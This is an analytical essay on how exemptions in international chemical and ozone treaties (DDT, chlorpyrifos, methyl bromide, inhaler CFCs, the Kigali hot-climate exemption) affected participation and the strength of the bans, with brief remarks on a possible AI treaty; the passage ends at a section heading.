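# Exemptions in treaty bans: whether they win participation or weaken the prohibition

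## What exemptions are and how to tell whether they help

International treaties ban or restrict many dangerous things, including ozone-destroying gases, toxic pesticides, mercury and chemical weapons. Most of these bans still allow some uses. An exemption is permission for a named use or user to continue despite a ban or phase-out. Governments usually negotiate exemptions together with the ban, and people who work on these treaties disagree about whether exemptions help the ban or weaken it. Anyone drafting a treaty to restrict advanced AI would face the same disagreement.

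The treatment of the insecticide DDT illustrates the bargain. In December 2000, delegates from 122 countries met in Johannesburg to finish what became the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, a treaty against toxic chemicals that break down slowly, travel long distances and build up in living tissue. The draft covered twelve chemicals, and DDT was hard to ban because malaria programmes sprayed it on the inside walls of houses. Down To Earth's *Pact on pollutants* reported that an earlier round had produced agreement on eight of the twelve, but not on DDT. In Johannesburg, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–9 December 2000* (2000), South Africa and Tanzania said that phasing out DDT depended on affordable alternatives, while many campaign groups wanted it eliminated. The delegates put DDT in a separate annex for restricted chemicals. Parties (the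 states bound by the treaty) may go on making and using it for disease control if they follow World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, notify the treaty's secretariat and report every three years. Kapp's *New international convention allows use of DDT for malaria control* reported that the WHO had lobbied for this. The treaty took effect in 2004 and has 186 parties, according to the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, the official record of signatures and ratifications.

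One reading of this history, the participation claim, is that the exemption made the ban broader and brought in more members, because countries with malaria would otherwise have refused to list DDT or refused to ratify. The opposing entrenchment claim is that exemptions protect the users who cause the remaining harm, make their use legal, and give them a reason to seek extensions, so the ban mostly binds people who had already stopped.

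Both claims came up again in 2025, over the insecticide chlorpyrifos. IPEN's *Quick Views for the Conferences of the Parties* (2025), a briefing from a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, argued that a complete prohibition was feasible because more than 50 countries had already banned chlorpyrifos fully or partially and alternatives existed for all uses. The parties listed chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions. The head of PAN India, another campaign group, nonetheless told the magazine Down To Earth that he was glad there was finally a global consensus (*Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*).

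The evidence offered for a general weakening of the ban is a count of chemicals and exemptions. Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* cites a 2023 IPEN analysis, which found that the parties added 18 chemicals or chemical classes to the elimination annex in 2001–11 and only eight in 2012–22, with more exemptions in the second decade. This fits the entrenchment claim, but it could also have happened because governments dealt first with chemicals that few people still needed. Both claims could also be true of one treaty at different dates. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, reviewed 147 articles and concluded that treaty texts generally reflect compromises acceptable to all the major participants, and that the same interests keep working on the treaty after its adoption, so the rules applied in practice often differ from the written ones.

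### Exemptions and their neighbours

InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, defines an exemption as an exclusion from the scope of a convention. This definition is confusing because it covers both permissions that somebody has to claim and uses that were never banned.

An exemption allows a use that the ban covers, but someone has to register, report or apply to continue it, as countries that spray DDT must. A scope exclusion is a use that the ban never covers, so nobody has to ask for permission or renew it. The Stockholm Convention's controls, for example, do not apply to quantities for laboratory-scale research, so a chemist with a vial of DDT for that purpose does not have to register it. An exemption that renews by default can differ little from an exclusion. Under the same treaty, some listed chemicals may be used as intermediates in closed industrial systems for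 ten years, and a new notification from the government concerned adds another ten unless the parties decide otherwise.

A longer timetable delays a ban without changing its coverage. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Most developed countries had to start cutting in 2019, while China, Brazil and Mexico had to freeze their levels in 2024 and make a first 10% cut by 2029, according to *Flexibility Mechanisms in the Global Plastics Treaty* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

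A reservation is a unilateral statement by which a state, on signing or ratifying, purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. That is the definition in the Centre for International Law's text of the *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*. The Stockholm Convention allows no reservations. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, does, and Norway and Japan hold reservations on the minke whale that have enabled trade between them, as the Environmental Investigation Agency points out. (A CITES reservation concerns a single species listing and comes after the listing, so it works much like an opt-out under another name.)

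An opt-out from an amendment lets an existing member decline a later addition to the treaty. Under the Stockholm Convention, a party has one year to give notice that it cannot accept a new listing, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page. Twenty parties, including China, India and Russia, have instead declared that no new listing binds them until they ratify it; the University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* names them. Canada, one of the twenty, accepted one of three amendments then open to it in 2022, according to the United Nations' *C.N.120.2022.TREATIES-XXVII.15* (2022). A country that sprays DDT under the exemption still has to report on it, whereas a country that opts out of a listing has no obligations under the treaty for that chemical.

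### How a substance gets onto the list

Listing is the decision to add a substance or activity to a treaty's annex of controlled items. Under the Stockholm Convention, the process starts when a party proposes a chemical and submits evidence that it persists, accumulates in organisms, travels far and does harm. A review committee of government-designated experts screens the proposal and then writes a risk profile. If the committee finds that global action is warranted, it evaluates possible controls, including alternatives to the chemical and the effects on society. A proposal can proceed without full scientific certainty. The committee makes a recommendation to the Conference of the Parties, which decides by consensus or, as a last resort, by a three-fourths majority of the parties present and voting, with one vote each. Bargaining over exemptions reaches its decisive stage at the Conference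 because the listing decision also determines which uses may continue.

A state can therefore withhold consent twice, first by resisting the listing at the Conference and then by declining to accept it afterwards. An exemption may secure the listing without securing that acceptance. Indian pesticide manufacturers, with their government's support, led the opposition to listing chlorpyrifos and obtained a five-year exemption for farming, animal health and termite control, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*. But India is one of the states that are bound by a new listing only once they ratify it, so the exemption did not by itself bring India under the ban.

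### The arithmetic of participation

Suppose that states with a share p0 of world use would join a ban without exemptions, and that states with a larger share p1 would join a ban that exempts a fraction e of their use. States outside the ban carry on as before. The strict ban removes p0 of world use and the ban with exemptions removes p1 × (1 − e), so the ban with exemptions removes more whenever

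e < 1 − p0/p1

Suppose, purely for illustration, that world use is 100 units, p0 is 60%, p1 is 90% and e is 20%. The strict ban removes 60 units. The ban with exemptions covers 90 units, exempts 18 of them and removes the other 72. The break-even point is 1 − 60/90, or one third, so the strict ban would remove more only if exemptions covered more than a third of members' use.

The net gain is 12 units because the newcomers give up 24 of their 30 units, while states that would have joined anyway now keep 12 of the 60 they would have given up. If only the newcomers, who need the exemption to join, could claim it, the ban would remove 84 units, a gain of another 12. But a rule that rewards holding out will presumably lead more states to hold out.

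The result also depends on whether exempted use grows or shrinks. If the 18 exempted units grow by 5% a year and everything else stays constant, they reach 30 units after about ten and a half years. The ban with exemptions then removes only 60 units a year and loses its yearly advantage, though its total removals since the start stay ahead for roughly twenty years. If exempted use shrinks instead, the yearly advantage widens from 12 units towards 30.

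All of this assumes that every unit does equal harm, which is about right when harm grows with total quantity. Each tonne of DDT, for example, adds to the load in soil, fat and breast milk, so a ban that removes 72% of use prevents roughly 72% of the harm. The assumption fails when a single breach can cause most of the harm, as one release of a contagious pathogen could.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the 100 units are 100 separate facilities, each with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The strict ban leaves 40 facilities running and the ban with exemptions leaves 28. The chance of at least one disaster within a year is 33% under the strict ban and 25% with exemptions, so exemptions still help. Over ten years the chances rise to 98% and 94%, so the advantage nearly disappears even if exempted use doesn't grow. Better security reduces the risk more than a smaller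 quantity at each facility would. If inspections cut the risk at the 18 exempted facilities to a tenth, the ten-year chance falls to 69%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the ten facilities outside the treaty. Participation therefore matters for single-breach harm too, but the number of exempted holders and the security at each of them matter more than their share of world use.

### Four tests

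Nobody can look up p0 and p1 for a real treaty. Four questions can stand in for them:

1. Did a state make its consent depend on the exemption?
2. Would that state have joined anyway?
3. Did the exempted use shrink, persist or grow?
4. Who asked for renewal?

The DDT record suggests but does not establish that consent depended on the exemption. South Africa and Tanzania attached a condition to phasing out DDT, which falls short of threatening to stay out of the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin left country names out of parts of its account because some of the bargaining took place in confidential groups. Stated conditions are also weak evidence, since a government that admits it would sign anyway loses its bargaining power. Tanzania ratified in April 2004, and *DDT* (van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, 2025) does not list it among the 21 countries that have ever entered the DDT register.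 Seven of those 21 had last used DDT before 2004. For countries like these, the exemption looks more like insurance than a need, though insurance can also be worth demanding.

Whether a state would have joined anyway is harder still, because there is no observed history in which the exemption failed. Positions also move. South Africa had suspended DDT spraying in 1996 under pressure from environmentalists and went back to it after the malaria epidemic of 1999–2000, so it might have given a different answer to a total ban three years earlier. (Its malaria cases then fell from 64,622 in 2000 to 8,016 in 2003, Kapp reports, though the government had brought in a new drug treatment as well.)

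The delegates in Johannesburg made other concessions alongside the DDT exemption. Developing countries secured a promise of new and additional money for their full incremental costs, and language that made their own compliance depend on it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin described financing as the big issue for them. No one can therefore credit a later ratification to the DDT exemption alone. A state may also get what it wants and still not join. The United States won exemptions for trace contaminants and for articles already in use, and avoided a rule that would have bound it automatically to new listings. It signed in May 2001 but has never ratified. No one can observe which states would have joined without an exemption, so statistical studies of treaty design try to get around this by comparing many treaties.

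It is easier to establish whether the exempted use continued, but the answer depends on the year. *Global Trends in the Use of Insecticides to Control Vector-Borne Diseases*, a survey with data from 125 countries, found DDT use fairly constant from 2000 through 2009, so an assessment in 2009 would have concluded that the use had persisted. *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017) found a 30% decline over 2001–2014. By 2023 use had fallen to 369 tonnes, 94% below its 2008 peak of 6,170, and only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still sprayed it.

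The fall does not prove that the treaty's conditions worked. India accounts for most of the recent decline, and resistance in the target insects was a major reason countries switched, as Ethiopia did in 2009. Continued use would be just as ambiguous, because it can reflect either real need or lock-in, where equipment, stocks and past investment keep a user from switching.

The DDT exemption has no expiry date, so countries don't formally ask to renew it. The closest they come is opposing an end date. When African countries proposed a 2020 deadline for providing alternatives, India opposed it and the parties did not accept it, according to Down To Earth's *India opposes 2020 deadline for DDT ban*. India was the largest user of DDT and, through a state-owned company, the largest producer. UNEP's *Alternatives to DDT* reported that this company, by then the world's only maker of DDT, had committed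 to phasing out production by 2024. In November 2024 India indicated that it had stopped producing DDT for its own use but still made it for export. Its customers include South Africa and Zimbabwe. South Africa told the treaty's DDT experts that it still needs DDT in the short term because effective alternatives cost more and are complicated to procure, which is close to the condition it had set in Johannesburg.

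## Inhalers and methyl bromide: yearly exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

The DDT exemption has no end date. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, some exemptions instead cover a fixed quantity for a fixed period, usually one year, and lapse unless the government applies again. Governments used this process on a large scale for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which pushed medicine out of asthma inhalers, and for methyl bromide, a toxic gas. Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests, weeds and diseases in soil before planting, and food businesses used it to treat buildings and stored goods.

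Both exemptions eventually fell to zero. But the parties exempted more than 16,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, the year by which developed countries were due to phase it out, and the dispute over such quantities led to a special meeting and a lawsuit. The inhaler exemption went through much the same review under stricter criteria.

### From nomination to allocation

The last methyl bromide exemption began in early 2024, when Canada nominated 2.85 tonnes for a nursery on Prince Edward Island that grows strawberry runners, the young plants from which fruit growers start their fields. In a nomination, a country states the use, the quantity and the year, and explains why alternatives would not work. Canada cited local growing conditions, groundwater rules that blocked the main substitute fumigants, and the cost of raising runners in an artificial substrate instead of soil.

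The treaty's secretariat sent the nomination to a committee of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the parties on alternatives and exemption requests. The committee questioned Canada and agreed by consensus to recommend the full amount, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). It could also have recommended part of the amount or none, or said that it couldn't assess the nomination without more information. The committee starts from the quantity that the parties last approved and from standard assumptions that it can't change without their agreement. It treats an alternative as technically feasible if growers using it could control pests well enough to keep producing the crop to existing market standards. It also considers whether production would still be profitable.

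TEAP only advises. At their annual meeting that autumn, the parties approved the 2.85 tonnes, minus any available stocks, and noted Canada's commitment not to nominate for 2026 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVI/8*). The national government then allocates the quantity. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency did this by regulation. EPA (2006) set out which uses qualified for 2006 and how much methyl bromide companies could produce, import or release from inventory for them. For inhalers, the agency allotted CFCs to named companies.

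The procedure assumes that a government can estimate its own users' needs a year ahead, which may not be possible for civil aviation, the next likely applicant. Aircraft still rely on halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that operators now draw from old stocks. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) estimated that these stocks will run out around 2035, give or take four years, and warned that no individual country will be able to work out its civil aviation needs year by year.

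### Two tests of need

In 1992, the parties adopted decision IV/25, the test for essential uses, at the Copenhagen meeting that also brought forward the end of CFC production. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no available alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, companies may make new supplies only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to limit the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need.

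Decision IX/6 set a separate test for methyl bromide in 1997. A use is critical if the nominating government determines that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption, and if no technically and economically feasible alternative is available to the user and suited to the crop and circumstances. The condition about stocks is almost the same as in the essential-use test. The applicant must also show an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved domestically, which goes further than the essential-use test.

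The methyl bromide test is looser in most other respects. A strawberry grower could plausibly claim that suddenly losing yield would disrupt the strawberry market, but could hardly claim to be necessary for health or critical for the functioning of society. Under the test's wording, the applicant's own government also makes the first judgment. And since an alternative has to suit the user's circumstances, a fumigant that works in one country may not count as an alternative in another, even when the obstacle is a regulation in the applicant's own country. On Prince Edward Island, for example, the provincial government accepts only mixtures containing methyl bromide for disinfesting soil.

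Decision IX/6 sets no threshold for a significant disruption, and the experts also struggled with its other terms. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004), the methyl bromide committee was still asking the parties in 2004, seven years after they adopted the test, how to judge economic feasibility, how to handle requests for more gas than before, and how much effort on alternatives was "appropriate".

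### How inhalers moved off CFCs

Developed countries had to stop making and importing CFCs on 1 January 1996, before CFC-free inhalers were widely available. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)603* (1998) put the CFCs used in inhalers worldwide at about 10,000 tonnes a year, for around 500 million inhalers. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* lists the quantities the parties exempted. Its figures cover all exempted CFCs, most of which went into inhalers.

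| Year | CFCs exempted (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 1998 | 11,989 |
| 2000 | 8,367 |
| 2002 | 7,134 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 |
| 2006 | 2,039 |
| 2008 | 937 |
| 2009 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2011 | 1,263 |
| 2012 | 908 |

The review treated only some inhaled medicines as essential. The parties never exempted CFCs for steroid nasal sprays, because patients had alternatives, as the US drug regulator, the FDA, noted when it proposed dropping those sprays from its own list of essential uses.

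The case for exempting inhalers for asthma and chronic lung disease was stronger, and the exempted quantity did not keep falling under yearly review. It stayed near 7,000 tonnes from 2001 to 2003 and rose in 2004. Drug companies had to reformulate each medicine with a new propellant, usually a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), or turn it into a dry powder, and then obtain a new licence. A government that quickly phased out CFC inhalers also made some patients pay more, because patents protected many of the new inhalers while the old ones had cheap generic versions.

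In 2003 the parties added a deadline to the review. A developed country would get no more CFCs after the parties' December 2005 meeting unless it had submitted a plan for phasing out domestic use of CFC inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, the common reliever drug. The Ozone Secretariat later cited this as an example of a fixed cut-off inside the exemption process. Exempted quantities fell by 57% in 2005. The deadline may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because new inhalers were reaching the market in the same years. In the United States, EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) allotted 1,820 tonnes to inhaler makers for 2005, and the EPA rule for 2007 allotted 167. The FDA ended salbutamol's essential-use status at the end of 2008, while patents still covered the replacements.

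The total jumped in 2010 because developing countries reached their own CFC deadline and those that made inhalers had to start applying. With the market for CFCs shrinking, TEAP (2009) warned that supplies of suitable quality were uncertain after 2009. It urged the parties to complete the switch as quickly as possible and to look for stocks that their owners would otherwise destroy. China received the last inhaler exemption, about 183 tonnes for 2015. By 2016, affordable CFC-free versions of all inhaled treatments were available worldwide, according to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), a notice from a United Nations technology centre.

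The use of CFCs in inhalers had a clear medical justification and took twenty years to end. Most of the propellants that replaced CFCs are greenhouse gases that the Kigali Amendment now phases down. In 2026, TEAP counted at least ten companies developing inhalers with less harmful propellants, and a first product had gone on sale in the United Kingdom.

### The 2005 ban and the special meeting

Article 2H of the treaty required developed countries to cut methyl bromide in steps from their 1991 levels. They had to reach a 70% cut in 2003 and end production and imports on 1 January 2005. Developing countries with later deadlines and access to funding, known as Article 5 parties, had until 2015. The article also lets the parties permit whatever quantity is necessary for uses they agree are critical.

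Governments submitted more than 140 nominations for 2005, totaling 18,704 tonnes. The United States alone asked for 10,754 tonnes, about 42% of its 1991 baseline of roughly 25,500 tonnes. In 2003 and 2004, the last two years before the ban, the treaty had limited its production and imports to 30% of that baseline each year, so the United States was asking for more under the ban than it had been allowed in either year.

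The parties failed to settle the methyl bromide exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003, so 113 of them met again in Montreal in March 2004. By then TEAP had recommended 13,158 of the 15,838 tonnes requested in the first round. Much of this rested on weak evidence. TEAP had earlier classed 47 nominations, for 10,514 tonnes, as "noted", which meant that it could not determine why an alternative was not feasible but had accepted the government's statement that it was not. The parties told TEAP to decide for or against these nominations. It then recommended 44 of the 47 in whole or in part, for 8,511 tonnes, nearly two thirds of the total it recommended.

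An exchange about Californian strawberries showed how much pressure the experts were under. A growers' representative told the meeting that the recommended quantity was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. The committee's co-chair, Jonathan Banks, agreed on the spot, on the ground that no industry could switch to alternatives in a single season. The European Community objected that this was unfair to others, including those of its member states that had no representatives at the meeting and might have argued for similar changes. Banks then explained that he had only repeated the figure, and that his committee could not change a recommendation in the middle of a meeting. The committee took up the American request at its own meeting a few days later. (Spain, which had supplied extra information, got its additional quantity directly from the parties.)

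Environmental groups at the meeting wanted total exemptions held below 30% of the baseline. They argued that small countries would take a higher total as a sign that the needs of the largest users counted for more than their own early efforts. Other speakers warned that too little flexibility could block consensus. The compromise gave each country a total for its critical uses and, where stocks could cover part of the need, a lower limit on new production and imports. The United States had promoted this idea as a "double cap". It later reported acquiring 7,613 tonnes of new methyl bromide for critical uses in 2005, the first year of the ban. That was just under 30% of its baseline, almost exactly the previous year's limit.

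The United States also wanted multi-year exemptions, and several delegations supported three-year approvals in the talks beforehand. TEAP thought that multi-year approvals might discourage growers from adopting alternatives. The parties kept approvals to one year and postponed considering longer ones.

### Stocks and *NRDC v. EPA*

Under decision IX/6, companies may produce methyl bromide for critical uses only if existing stocks cannot supply enough. American companies held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004 and 9,974 tonnes a year later, according to figures from the EPA's website that TEAP reproduced. The 2004 stock was larger than the entire US exemption for 2005, which was 9,553 tonnes. Yet the EPA did not publish these totals until September 2006, long after the parties had approved new production. An environmental group had told the 2004 meeting that US stocks exceeded 40% of the baseline,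 and the EPA's figures later put them at about half of the baseline.

The main argument for producing more was that private companies owned the stocks. A distributor might have promised its gas to other customers, or might refuse to sell it to government-approved growers. TEAP accepts that stocks may be unavailable for such reasons, and that an industry needs some reserve for emergencies. These points justify leaving part of the stocks unused, but they don't explain why the parties had to set the production limit without an official figure for the stocks.

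The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, challenged the EPA's rule for 2005 in court, arguing that it allowed new production while usable stocks remained, contrary to the parties' decisions. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the challenge in *NRDC v. EPA* in August 2006. American law lets the EPA exempt critical uses to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol, and the court read this as a reference to the treaty the Senate had approved, not to the parties' later decisions. The court doubted that the constitution allowed those decisions to bind American courts, because an international body would then in effect be making American law. It treated the decisions as political commitments between governments.

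The ruling matters for exemptions in general because nearly all the conditions on methyl bromide, including the market disruption test, the duty to use stocks first and the yearly tonnage, were set in decisions made after the treaty. The ruling meant that nobody could enforce those conditions against the EPA in an American court. Other governments could still press the United States at the next yearly meeting, and US exemptions kept falling.

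### The decline after 2005

TEAP's figures for developed countries, in tonnes, show how far the exemption shrank.

| Year of use | Requested, all | Approved, all | Requested, US | Approved, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 10,754 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 9,386 | 8,082 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 7,418 | 6,749 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 6,415 | 5,356 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,958 | 4,262 |
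| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 3,299 | 3,235 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,388 | 2,055 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 1,188 | 994 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 692 | 562 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 | 442 |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 377 | 377 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 | 235 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

US requests for methyl bromide exemptions fell from 29% of the 1991 baseline for 2007 to 25% for 2008 and about 19.5% for 2009. The last request, which was for 3.24 tonnes for 2017, did not result in an exemption, and the United States has not applied since.

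From 2005 to 2014 the approved total fell by about a third a year on average, mainly because governments asked for less each time. Refusals account for only a small part of the fall. In most years up to 2013 the parties approved between 80% and 86% of what governments asked for, and from 2014 to 2016 they approved almost everything. Yearly review may have caused some of the drop in requests, since a government that expects questions will trim its request in advance, and in 2004 the parties asked applicants for a national strategy for ending their critical uses. The table doesn't show how much of the drop came from review and how much from the spread of alternatives, which might have happened anyway.

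TEAP cautions that a falling exemption is not direct evidence that growers had switched to alternatives, because they may have been using up stockpiled methyl bromide. In the United States, this could have made early progress look greater than it was. It cannot account for the whole decline, since the 9,974 tonnes left at the end of 2005 would have covered only about one year of exempted use at the 2005 level.

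Countries gave up their methyl bromide exemptions at very different speeds. The European Community requested 5,754 tonnes for 2005 and nothing for 2009, while the United States took eight years longer to stop. Some of the smallest exemptions hardly changed: Canada's was 5.261 tonnes in every year from 2015 to 2020, and Australia's stayed between 28 and 32 tonnes for a decade. The yearly procedure evidently allowed countries to stop quickly, stop slowly or continue at a steady level for years, so the outcome must have depended a good deal on what each government wanted.

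Canada was the only party to nominate in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions approved by Meetings of the Parties* lists no approval after that year's meeting, and TEAP received no nominations in 2026. TEAP dates the last nomination to 2025, which fits the year of use better than the year the nomination was made. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) shows no item on critical uses in the provisional agenda for the parties' November 2026 meeting. A separate exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment has never been subject to this review, and it still covered about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2024. That total includes soil treatment for nursery crops in the United States, the only country to class that use as quarantine.

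Expert review covers only users who apply for exemptions, so use can continue after nominations end. TEAP estimates that users hold around 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks, and surveys have found methyl bromide in sectors that no exemption covers. Researchers have also found unexplained emissions from China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. If illegal use accounts for at least half of those emissions, it is larger than the entire legal exemption was in 2012.

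### How the critics' case has held up

The sociologist Brian Gareau gave the fullest critical account in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013). He argued that the United States had used the exemption to protect its strawberry industry, and that concern for markets had replaced the precaution behind the treaty's earlier success with CFCs. The record of 2004 supports much of this. The test for exemptions was about markets, the largest user received the largest exemption, and the experts recommended thousands of tonnes that they had at first been unable to justify.

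The 2005 accounts also suggest that some governments had asked for far more than growers needed. The European Community used 2,530 tonnes out of an authorised 4,393, and Japan used 547 out of 748. (Israel used practically all of its 1,089. The American figures leave out gas from older stocks, so they don't allow the same comparison.)

The later decline counts against a stronger claim, that such an exemption would become permanent. US approvals had fallen by 94% by the year Gareau's book appeared, and they ended three years later. In 2004 an environmental group called multi-year guarantees a blank cheque for indefinite use, but the parties never gave those guarantees, so its warning was never tested. The criticism still holds for the delay, which lasted twelve years in the American case, and for the methyl bromide authorised during it. From 2005 to 2025 the parties authorised about 62,000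 tonnes as critical uses, two thirds of it for the United States. More than 60% of the total fell in the first three years, when the evidence behind the nominations was weakest.

In a 2005 article on the economics of critical use, the economists Stephen DeCanio and Catherine Norman examined how to apply the economic part of the test. This is difficult because a loss to growers is not the same as a disruption of the market. Suppose a ban cuts every grower's yield by 10%. If nobody can use the gas, the price of the crop rises and consumers bear part of the loss, so a forecast that multiplies the lost yield by the old price overstates the harm to growers. But if competitors abroad may keep using the gas, as Article 5 parties could until 2015, the price rises less and the growers under the ban bear more of the loss. Whether growers can afford an alternative can therefore depend on who else has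 to switch.

The years after 2005 suggest that most growers needed time to switch to alternatives. Banks had told the 2004 meeting that alternatives often existed and that the speed of transition was the obstacle, and the Californian growers said they already used alternatives on more than 30% of their land. Such users needed a timetable, but the formal test was whether any feasible alternative existed, so governments had a reason to argue each year that none did. The committee sometimes got round this by accepting a quantity of methyl bromide to allow time for the transition.

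### Whether the exemption bought consent

The parties adopted the 2005 phase-out date and the critical-use test at the same meeting in 1997, which suggests the two were part of one deal. Two years earlier, they had agreed that developed countries would halve their methyl bromide consumption by 2005 and end it in 2010. Bringing the phase-out forward by five years was a large concession from the countries that used most of the gas, and it's plausible that they would have resisted without an exemption.

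It is harder to say that the United States would have refused the ban without the exemption. American law already required an end to methyl bromide in 2001, four years before the treaty's new date, and Congress did not postpone that deadline until 1998, when it moved it to 2005 to match the treaty. The country had therefore formally accepted a stricter ban than the one the exemption supposedly persuaded it to agree to. But Congress gave up the stricter deadline once farmers objected, and it could have weakened the treaty date in the same way.

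The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change a phase-out date by what the treaty calls an adjustment, which binds every party that has accepted controls on the substance, without a new ratification. A government therefore had to bargain before a date was adopted, because it couldn't stay out of the result afterwards, as India can with a new listing under the Stockholm Convention. The 2005 phase-out date for methyl bromide was already binding by 2004, when delegates warned that too little flexibility could block consensus. The question then was whether the large users would comply with a ban they had already accepted. At that stage the exemption secured compliance, or at least the appearance of it, but no new participation.

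Whether the exemption was justified depends on what would have happened without it. Under the previous schedule, the United States could have produced and imported up to half its baseline in each year from 2005 to 2009, or about 64,000 tonnes in all. The parties exempted about 34,000 tonnes for the United States over those five years and another 7,900 from 2010 to 2016. If the exemption made the 2005 ban possible, it left the United States with about a third less methyl bromide than the previous schedule allowed, and the 1997 deal also brought deeper cuts before 2005. If the United States would have accepted and obeyed a strict ban in 2005, the exemption allowed about 42,000 tonnes of additional methyl bromide and achieved nothing in return. A smaller exemption might also have been enough to secure the 2005 ban, and the unused European quantities suggest that the parties could have exempted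 less.

The exemption also made Article 5 parties less willing to accept further cuts. The European Community wanted them to accept further interim cuts before their 2015 deadline, and under an earlier decision the parties should have agreed on these in 2003. At the 2004 meeting, Article 5 parties refused to commit themselves until they knew how much methyl bromide rich countries would keep. Several had agreed to phase out the gas early with money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. They said they had done so on the understanding that developed countries would keep only relatively small quantities. Farmers who had given up the gas now had to compete with American farmers who still used it. The parties promised only to consider further cuts, "preferably by 2006", and told the fund's managers to be flexible with countries that fell behind.

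This did less damage than the Article 5 parties had feared. They had replaced 91.5% of their controlled uses by the 2015 deadline. TEAP credits this largely to investment projects that the fund, other governments and the countries themselves paid for. Four of the parties, Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa, then used the critical-use procedure. Their exemptions peaked at 388 tonnes in 2016, less than a twentieth of what the United States had received for 2006, its second year under the ban. The last exemption was for 19 tonnes, granted to South Africa for 2023.

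## The hot-climate exemption for air conditioning in the Kigali Amendment

In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), both of which deplete the ozone layer. Some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. The parties also created an exemption for air conditioners in very hot countries. Its terms were looser than those of the methyl bromide exemption, since a listed country only had to notify the secretariat, without requesting a quantity or proving a need.

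Eight countries claimed the exemption and all eight later gave it up. One reason seems to have been a rule that withheld Multilateral Fund money from exempted gas. Another is that the limits on HFCs were still so generous that most countries could meet them without an exemption.

The exemption is separate from a second concession, a later timetable, though the two are easy to confuse. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the tenth anniversary, gives the dates. Most developed countries began cutting HFC consumption in 2019 and must reach 85% below their baseline by 2036. Most Article 5 parties are in group 1, which had to freeze consumption in 2024, must start cutting in 2029 and must reach 80% below baseline by 2045. Ten Article 5 parties are in group 2: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates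 (UAE). They must freeze consumption in 2028, start cutting in 2032 and reach 85% below baseline by 2047. All of them except India can also claim the exemption.

### Heat and cost

An air conditioner has to remove more heat on a hotter day, just when its cooling capacity and efficiency fall. Pressures and temperatures inside the machine also rise, which can make it less reliable. Seidel, Huang and Andersen (2016), in *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption*, argued that alternatives to HFCs had not yet been adequately demonstrated under these conditions for every kind of air conditioner. The international standard for hot regions sets the performance test at 46°C and requires the machine to keep working at up to 52°C. The US Department of Energy and two United Nations programmes, one of them in Egypt, were then testing alternative refrigerants in such heat.

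The technical doubt about alternatives applied to only part of the cooling industry. According to Seidel and colleagues, proven alternatives already existed for household refrigerators, large chillers, supermarket systems and car air conditioning, even in hot climates. They concluded that stationary air conditioners that release heat into the outside air had the strongest claim to an exemption.

Hot countries also worried about cost. The UAE said at the Kigali meeting that finding suitable alternatives would take exceptional efforts that its government could not manage alone, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). It had complied with the treaty without money from the Multilateral Fund, but said it would raise its eligibility for support at the next year's meeting. Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait and others, wanted TEAP to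 estimate all the costs of converting from HFCs. Kuwait told delegates that cooling was a necessity in its region, not a luxury, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8–10 October 2016* (2016).

### Who asked for the exemption

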